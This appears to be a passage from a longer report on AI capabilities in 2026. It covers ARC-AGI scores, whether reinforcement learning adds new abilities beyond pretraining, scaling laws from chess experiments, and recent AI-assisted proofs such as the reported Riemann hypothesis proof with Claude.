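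The leading entries for the games used somewhat larger models. In June, the company Tufa Labs was in first place with Qwen 3.6, a general language model with 27 billion parameters that played each game by writing and running Python code. The second and third entries used Gemma 4, which has 31 billion parameters, to look at pictures of the game and choose actions. ARC Prize reports that Tufa Labs gained most from better base models and from letting the model see images, while the team's hand-built tools worsened its results. Tufa Labs later won the year's competition with a score of 72.56%.

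These systems were built only to solve grid puzzles, whereas GPT-3 and GPT-4o were general models that nobody had prepared for the test. A small model can use all its capacity for the puzzles, and its developers may also have used larger models to write its training material. The results show that specialized training can substitute for size on a narrow task, but size may still help a general model.

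Results from Anthropic's models suggest that making models larger helps. Haiku, Sonnet and Opus are the company's small, medium and large models, and it released these three within about two weeks of each other.

| Model | ARC-AGI-1 | ARC-AGI-2 | ARC-AGI-3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 89.0% | 61.3% | 2.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 96.5% | 83.9% | 72.4% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 98.5% | 93.3% | – |

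The gap between the small and medium models is 7.5 points on the first version and about 70 on the third. One would expect this pattern if larger models were better at handling new structure. But Anthropic doesn't publish the models' sizes, and they may also differ in training. Newer training can outweigh size. Thinking Machines' Inkling model scored 36.5% on ARC-AGI-2 in July, and Inkling Small scored 40.1% two weeks later.

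### Learning new rules or practising familiar ones

What the scores mean for the debate depends on whether models learned to work out new rules or developers made the puzzles familiar. The foundation believes that training on similar puzzles explains part of the progress on the first two versions. A developer can have a model invent puzzles, solve them and check the solutions, then train it on the reasoning that worked. After millions of repetitions, the training data would cover this kind of puzzle so densely that the hidden puzzles would hardly be new.

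The foundation cites Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think as evidence. While solving a puzzle given as a grid of numbers, the model wrote that 3 was green and 6 was magenta. ARC puzzles use the same colours for those numbers, but the prompt mentioned neither the test nor the colours. The model had evidently been trained on many such puzzles, though this doesn't show how much that training helped.

Even the original puzzles may have been less new than they looked. Vakde writes that the training puzzles in the first version contain every concept needed for its public evaluation puzzles. If so, the test mainly measures whether a model can combine familiar parts in new ways, and controlled experiments found that varied training data help most with this kind of task.

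Models that do well on the grids can fail at the games. Inkling 2 Small scored 81.7% on ARC-AGI-2 but 2.6% on ARC-AGI-3, while Claude Sonnet 5.5 scored 83.9% and 72.4%. If the grid scores reflected a general ability to discover rules, one would expect Inkling 2 Small to do better on the games. Differences in how the harnesses handle memory may explain part of the gap, since ARC Prize doesn't say which harness produced each score. But GPT-5.6 Sol had trouble with the games even after OpenAI fixed its memory.

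The evidence that models can adapt is stronger for the games. GPT-6 Astra almost completed a hidden set of games designed to differ from the public ones. With the adapter at maximum reasoning, it used fewer actions than the typical person on 96% of levels, and 51.7% fewer per level on average. It kept track of each game in its own compact notation, recording where objects were and what each control did. A model that had only memorized solutions to other games could not have done this.

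Practice could still have contributed. The foundation recruited its testers from the general public, and someone who had played thousands of puzzle games would probably also need fewer actions than those testers. Developers had about six months to study the public games before GPT-6 appeared, and only they know how many similar games they used in training. A model that learned from such practice how to explore, form a rule and test it would have gained a real ability to adapt. The third version does not measure how similar the hidden games were to the ones used in practice.

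A harness can supply the procedure instead. Zeng, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*, had models write each game's rules as a program, test the program against what happened and use it to plan. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 95% on the public games this way, compared with 38% when OpenAI had only improved its memory. The team reran games with low scores and kept the better result, which raised the figure somewhat. Even so, the model could evidently discover the rules of most of these games once people gave it a procedure. It mainly lacked the habit of working this way unprompted, which developers can train.

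The foundation describes GPT-6 Astra as meaningful progress towards generalization. It does not claim that the model has human-level general intelligence, partly because the games have fixed rules and definite goals. The foundation plans to launch a fourth version of the test in early 2027, with tasks that require inventing ideas as well as applying them. Launch-day scores will be the most informative, because developers will have had no chance to practise.

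## Reinforcement learning and new mathematics

In October and November 2026, AI models proved results that mathematicians and computer scientists had pursued for decades. The proofs were not in the models' training data, because no one had written them before. Leading developers now train models on text and also with reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for correct answers. Researchers disagree about whether reinforcement learning gives a model new abilities or helps it use its existing abilities more reliably. The answer affects how much credit for the new mathematics should go to model size.

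### Training on answers that a program can check

Pretraining, the stage that scaling laws describe, trains a model to predict what comes next in human-written text. Reinforcement learning starts from the pretrained model and has it attempt each problem many times. A program checks every attempt, for example by comparing the final answer with a known one, running the code or verifying a formal proof. Training then makes the model more likely to repeat the choices in successful attempts and less likely to repeat those in failed ones.

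GRPO, a common reinforcement learning method, compares a model's attempts at the same problem. Suppose 4 of 16 attempts succeed. A success earns 1 and a failure earns 0, so the average is 0.25. Each success is 0.75 above the average and each failure is 0.25 below it, and how much GRPO adjusts the model for each attempt depends on these differences. If all 16 attempts fail, the differences are zero and the model learns nothing from the problem. Reinforcement learning therefore needs a pretrained model that already succeeds occasionally.

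Imitation corrects the model at every token, while a reward may be a single number for thousands of tokens of reasoning. But a reward can reinforce an answer that nobody has written, and Sutton considers such feedback necessary for discovery.

### One attempt or many

To test whether a model has gained new abilities, researchers use a measure called pass@k, the share of problems it solves at least once in k attempts. If each attempt at a problem succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, the chance of at least one success is 1 − (1 − p)^k. The table applies this formula to an invented set of 100 problems. In each row, the model never solves the remaining problems.

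| Model | pass@1 | pass@16 | pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning: solves 80 problems, each 10% of the time | 8% | 65% | 80% |
| Sharpened: solves 60 problems, each 70% of the time | 42% | 60% | 60% |
| With new abilities: solves 90 problems, each 40% of the time | 36% | 90% | 90% |

In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?*, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) reported that, with enough attempts, pretrained models matched or beat the versions that had gone through reinforcement learning. The trained versions did better on a single attempt, although they can solve fewer problems than the originals. The researchers concluded that this training mainly makes a model more likely to use reasoning that the pretrained model already favours.

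In *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026), Shen, Li and colleagues contrast this with two other findings from 2025. Yuan and colleagues found that reinforcement learning combines skills from pretraining into new ones. Sun and colleagues found both effects, with sudden "grokking" on some problems and complete failure on others. If abilities can appear suddenly after long periods without progress, a comparison made after a short training run may miss them. In *ProRL* (2025), Liu, Diao and colleagues trained for much longer than usual and reported success on some tasks that the original model failed no matter how many attempts it was given.

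High values of k can also make the pretrained model look more capable than it is. If the answer is a whole number from 0 to 999, a model that guesses at random 1,000 times has a 63% chance of being right at least once, even if it has no ability to solve the problem.

The two sides also partly disagree about how unlikely success must be before an ability counts as absent. A language model gives every possible token at least a tiny probability, so in principle it could produce any proof before reinforcement learning begins. If a proof takes 20 steps and the model finds each with probability 1%, it will produce the whole proof about once in 10^40 attempts. If training raises the probability of each step to 90%, the model will succeed about once in eight attempts. One could call this sharpening, since every step was already possible, but no practical number of attempts would have revealed the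 ability before training.

### One law for size, pretraining and reinforcement learning

Shen's team used chess to study the dispute because they could control the training data and check every move. They pretrained models with 5 million to 1 billion parameters on human games, trained them to write out possible continuations before choosing a move, and then used reinforcement learning on puzzles. A model earned a reward only if every move in its solution was correct. The puzzles for training and testing shared no board positions with each other or with the human games.

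After reinforcement learning, scores followed a simple formula over the range they tested:

R(C) = R_ref + B × log₁₀(C/C_ref)

R is the share of puzzles solved at the first attempt, C is the compute spent on reinforcement learning, and R_ref is the value of R at a reference amount of compute, C_ref. Each tenfold increase in C adds B to R. If a model scores 30% at the reference amount and B is 8 points, it reaches 38% with ten times the compute and 46% with a hundred times.

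Both terms depended on pretraining. A lower pretraining loss predicted a higher score for the same amount of reinforcement learning, and B grew roughly in proportion to the logarithm of the number of pretraining tokens. Shen and colleagues combined this with a Hoffmann-type formula, which predicts pretraining loss from parameters and tokens. This gave them a single law for comparing ways to divide a budget among a larger model, more text and more reinforcement learning. In this law, extra parameters raise the final score by lowering the pretraining loss.

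For a model with 20 million parameters, the share of compute for reinforcement learning that gave the highest first-attempt success rate rose from 5% to 32% as the budget grew. In the larger models, reinforcement learning hardly raised success within 16 attempts and sometimes lowered it slightly, so more pretraining was often the better way to raise it. This is close to what Yue's team found.

On easy puzzles, reinforcement learning mostly strengthened correct moves that the model already preferred. On hard ones, it sometimes brought out correct moves to which the model had given almost no probability, but it also strengthened some wrong moves. Gains on some puzzles can offset losses on others, so a nearly flat pass@16 curve doesn't prove that a model has learned nothing new.

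Getting a model to play a neglected chess move is still a modest kind of novelty, because the rules allow only a limited number of moves in any position and the model has seen moves of every kind in human games. Outside chess, the team tested one language model with 1 billion parameters, using versions saved after 10 billion to 200 billion tokens of mathematical text. Longer pretraining again led to higher scores and faster improvement, but the team varied the amount of data, not the model's size.

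### Three results from 2026

OpenAI and Anthropic each announced on 26 October that one of their models had disproved the exponential time hypothesis, according to AFP's *Shock, vindication, regret* (2026). The hypothesis concerns 3-SAT, the problem of deciding whether n true-or-false variables can be set so that every condition in a list is met. Each condition offers three options, such as "A is true, or B is false, or C is true". Trying every assignment takes 2^n steps, about 10^30 for 100 variables. Cleverer methods had reduced the exponent, but under the hypothesis it must always grow in proportion to n. The exponent in the new algorithms grows more slowly.

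Many results in computer science assumed the hypothesis, so a model that repeated the prevailing view would have given the wrong answer. Anthropic's paper, *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT*, credits an internal Claude model with finding the core algorithm on 16 October without human input. OpenAI's refutation included a computer-checked proof. Lance Fortnow's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) reported that researchers posted simpler proofs within days. This suggests that the result needed no large body of new theory, although simplifying a proof is usually easier than finding one.

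In November, Sanjeev Khanna, Aaron Putterman and Junkai Song posted an algorithm for finding a minimum spanning tree, the set of links with the lowest total weight that connects every point in a network. Its running time grows in proportion to the number of links, and it uses no randomness. Aaronson reported that month that they described the main ideas as "entirely generated by AI", specifically OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra. The researchers verified, simplified and explained those ideas.

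Earlier work had come close to this result. Computer scientists had known since the 1990s how to reach the same speed by using random choices. In 2002 Seth Pettie and Vijaya Ramachandran published an algorithm without random choices that was as fast as any method based on comparing costs could be, up to a constant factor, but nobody knew how fast that was. The new work answered a question that researchers had already stated precisely and developed useful techniques for.

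The Riemann hypothesis limits how irregularly prime numbers are spread. There are 37,607,912,018 primes below a trillion, and the hypothesis implies that a standard formula for estimating this number is off by at most about 1.1 million. On 20 November, the Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge announced a proof he had found with Claude. It consists of 17 million lines of Lean, a language for proofs that computers can check. Williams's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (2026) reported that independent mathematicians verified it with several checking programs. The Lean Focused Research Organization and the Mathlib Initiative endorsed it the next day, according to MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026).

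### Old and new ideas in the Riemann proof

*Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Alpöge's account of the main ideas. The proof derives from a method that Sergei Stepanov used on a simpler version of the problem, with polynomials in place of whole numbers. To put an upper limit on the number of solutions to an equation, Stepanov built a polynomial that has every solution as a root repeated many times. A polynomial of degree 1,000 has at most 1,000 roots, counting repeats, so if each solution is a root repeated ten times, there can be at most 100 solutions.

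Repeated roots are hard to imitate with whole numbers. A repeated root of a polynomial is a root where the derivative is also zero, but a whole number has no derivative. The new proof replaces the repetitions with a chain of theta lifts, one for each repetition. A theta lift turns functions with one kind of symmetry into functions with another kind.

| Part of the argument | Origin |
|---|---|
| Using repeated roots to limit the number of solutions | Stepanov's method |
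| Theta lifts | An established tool in number theory |
| Ideas from Fourier analysis that work in a simplified setting | New, according to Alpöge |
| Moving from the simplified setting to a comparable one for the primes | Alpöge's guidance |
| Using about √X lifts for a sum over numbers up to X | Claude's suggestion |

For a sum up to one million, the last row means a chain of about 1,000 lifts. Alpöge thought this one suggestion would astonish other mathematicians. He writes that he guided the search to the right setting and that Claude then far outpaced him.

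This account comes from a participant who works for the company that made the model. Alpöge released the Lean code without a conventional paper, and he expects others to simplify the argument greatly. Lean can check that each step follows from earlier ones, but not which steps are original. Other mathematicians will be better able to judge originality once someone has written a readable version of the argument.

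### Could search have found the proofs?

A model with a reliable checker might find a new proof by trying known methods in many combinations. In the earlier example of a 20-step proof, the model finds each step with probability 1%. If a program can check only the finished proof, the model needs about 10^40 attempts. If a checker confirms each correct step before the model starts the next, the model needs about 100 attempts per step, or 2,000 in all. The model would be searching through familiar material, even though no one had seen the complete proof before.

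However, a proof checker confirms that a step is valid, not that it is useful. For example, 7 × 8 = 56 is valid but does not help prove the Riemann hypothesis. Nearly all valid statements are useless for any particular proof, so checking steps in Lean could not have shown that a chain of √X lifts was promising until much of the remaining argument was in place. Claude or Alpöge had to judge that the idea was worth pursuing. Search alone is therefore a poor explanation for the Riemann proof, but search guided by good judgement about known methods might explain it.

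Companies may also try models on many famous problems and announce only the successes, so the solved problems may be those that happened to suit AI. This explanation is weaker for the Riemann hypothesis. Mowshowitz quotes the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky's point that people had named it in advance, more often than any other problem, as a warning sign of dangerously advanced AI. A week before the announcement, the forecast on one site was still for a solution around 2035.

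The proofs are therefore strong evidence that models can combine familiar parts in new ways, even when the parts come from distant areas of mathematics. They count against the claim that current AI systems can handle only cases close to solved examples. They are weaker evidence that models can come up with rules missing from their training data, because Stepanov's method and theta lifts were both in the literature. Inventing a new technique is a high standard, since people also make many mathematical discoveries by combining known ones. A developer could test for this ability by training a model only on texts from before Stepanov's work and seeing whether it invents his method.

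### How much size contributed

Jared Kaplan, who led the 2020 scaling-law study and is now Anthropic's chief science officer, separates the effects of pretraining from those of later training. He points out in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that pretraining loss does not reflect reinforcement learning. oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026) gives Kaplan's figures for four OpenAI models, with their scores on a capability index called AECI.

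| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | About 0.904 | 127 |
| GPT-4.5 | About 0.876 | 137 |
| o1 | About 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | About 0.902 | 149 |

GPT-4.5, a larger model, had a lower loss than GPT-4o and scored 10 points higher. OpenAI's o3 scored 22 points higher than GPT-4o with almost no change in loss. That gain came from reinforcement learning and the test-time computation that reinforcement learning teaches a model to use. Three versions of Anthropic's Sonnet model also had nearly equal losses but scored 130, 133 and 140.

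OpenAI's pretraining loss changed little in the almost three years from GPT-4 to GPT-5.2, so Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, attributes nearly all the progress in that time to reasoning and to training after pretraining. Progress sped up during those years. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* found that the best score on a broad index of tests rose almost twice as fast after April 2024 as before. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found strong evidence of acceleration on three of four measures and credits reasoning models for it.

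The mathematical results came after pretraining had started to improve again. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, fitted two straight lines to OpenAI's figures and found that the loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, seven times as fast. According to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026), OpenAI's models began to produce groundbreaking mathematics at a loss of about 0.76, compared with 0.91 for GPT-4. OpenAI measured these losses on a small sample of its own code, and Ord suspects the sudden change is an artefact of the measurement.

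OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026, *Perplexity and Intelligence*), thinks that pretraining supplies most of a model's intelligence and that other methods mostly make use of it. This explanation fits both periods. The chess experiments support part of it, since models with a lower pretraining loss scored better after the same amount of reinforcement learning. But a lower loss can come from more parameters, more or better data, or better training methods, so the recent fall in loss does not show that the models grew.

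Anthropic's Kaplan writes that algorithmic progress has dominated the growth in capabilities in recent years, and that the company used fewer than 10^26 operations to train most of the Claude models it released in 2026. Some of those models were among the most capable in the world. Anthropic's Sam McCandlish added that outsiders had generally overestimated the company's training compute, according to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026). backslashN (2026) notes in *backslashN's Shortform* that the total includes reinforcement learning. In a reply there, Vladimir Nesov points out that Anthropic's largest models may have used more, since the claim covers only "most" of the models.

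10^26 operations is still about 170 times the compute Hoffmann's team used to train Chinchilla. At Chinchilla's ratio of 20 tokens per parameter, that is enough to train a dense model with about 900 billion parameters on 18 trillion tokens. A model that uses only some of its parameters for each token could have a larger total with the same compute. We can therefore infer a limit on compute from Anthropic's figure, but little about size.

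Dividing the credit between algorithms and scale is also hard because they affect each other. *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (Davidson, 2026) gives an invented example in which a design saves a factor of 1.1 in compute for a run of 10^20 operations and a factor of 4 for a run of 10^25. Suppose a developer adopts the design while moving from the smaller run to the larger. Matching the new run with the old design would take 4 × 10^25 operations, or 400,000 times the compute of the original run. The design contributed a factor of 1.1 to this gain if measured at the small scale and a factor of 4 if measured at the large scale. Both figures are correct because most of the benefit appears only when the developer has both the better design and the larger run.

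Kaplan calls compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research, partly because researchers need it to discover better algorithms. Large compute budgets can therefore speed up progress even when they aren't spent on larger models. To find out how much model size contributed to the Riemann proof, researchers would have to give a smaller model the same problem, training, human guidance and search budget.

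### Work that no program can check

Yudkowsky expects the methods behind the Riemann proof to make AI very good at anything one can definitely test. Much work can't be definitely tested, such as choosing a research question or advising a government. Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks with verifiable answers and on open-ended ones. One would expect this gap if recent progress depends on automatic rewards, because developers can easily generate them for proofs and programs but not for judgements that experts dispute.

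*Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data* (Uzunoglu, Revsine and colleagues, 2026) presents a theory of how models make discoveries, which shows why checking matters so much. In this theory, the facts that appear exactly once in a training set indicate how much remains unseen. If 200 of 1,000 training statements appear only once, the chance that the next statement will be new is about 20%. A model whose probabilities match real frequencies should therefore give about 20% of its probability to unseen statements, and any discovery must be among them.

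Most unseen statements are false. The theory assumes a "frontier" of plausible candidates, each of which has a probability between α and β of being true. The ratio of discoveries to false statements on the frontier must then satisfy:

α/(1 − α) ≤ discoveries/false statements ≤ β/(1 − β)

If every candidate has a 50% chance of being true, the model produces one false statement for each discovery. At 90%, it makes nine discoveries for each false statement, but most will be small advances on what people already know. At 1%, it produces 99 false statements for each discovery. That many false statements hardly matter if a program can test a million candidates a day, but if each test is a month-long experiment, checking 100 candidates one after another takes more than eight years.

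The team tested the theory by training models to propose chemical formulas with given properties and DNA sequence changes with given effects. They counted a correct answer as a discovery if researchers had published it only after the model's training data ended. Models made more discoveries when their training data contained more facts that appeared only once. This held for two families of models and different amounts of reasoning, and more varied training data could not explain it. Repeated training on the same data weakened the effect, because the models' probabilities then matched real frequencies less well.

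The theory probably matters less for mathematics, where a true statement follows from the axioms even if few people have written it down. It is more relevant to sciences where existing data make an idea plausible without settling whether it is true. Uzunoglu and colleagues varied the training data but not the number of parameters, and their formulas do not include model size. Model size could still matter, because a larger model may assign less probability to implausible candidates. Training models of several sizes on the same collection of facts would show whether it does.
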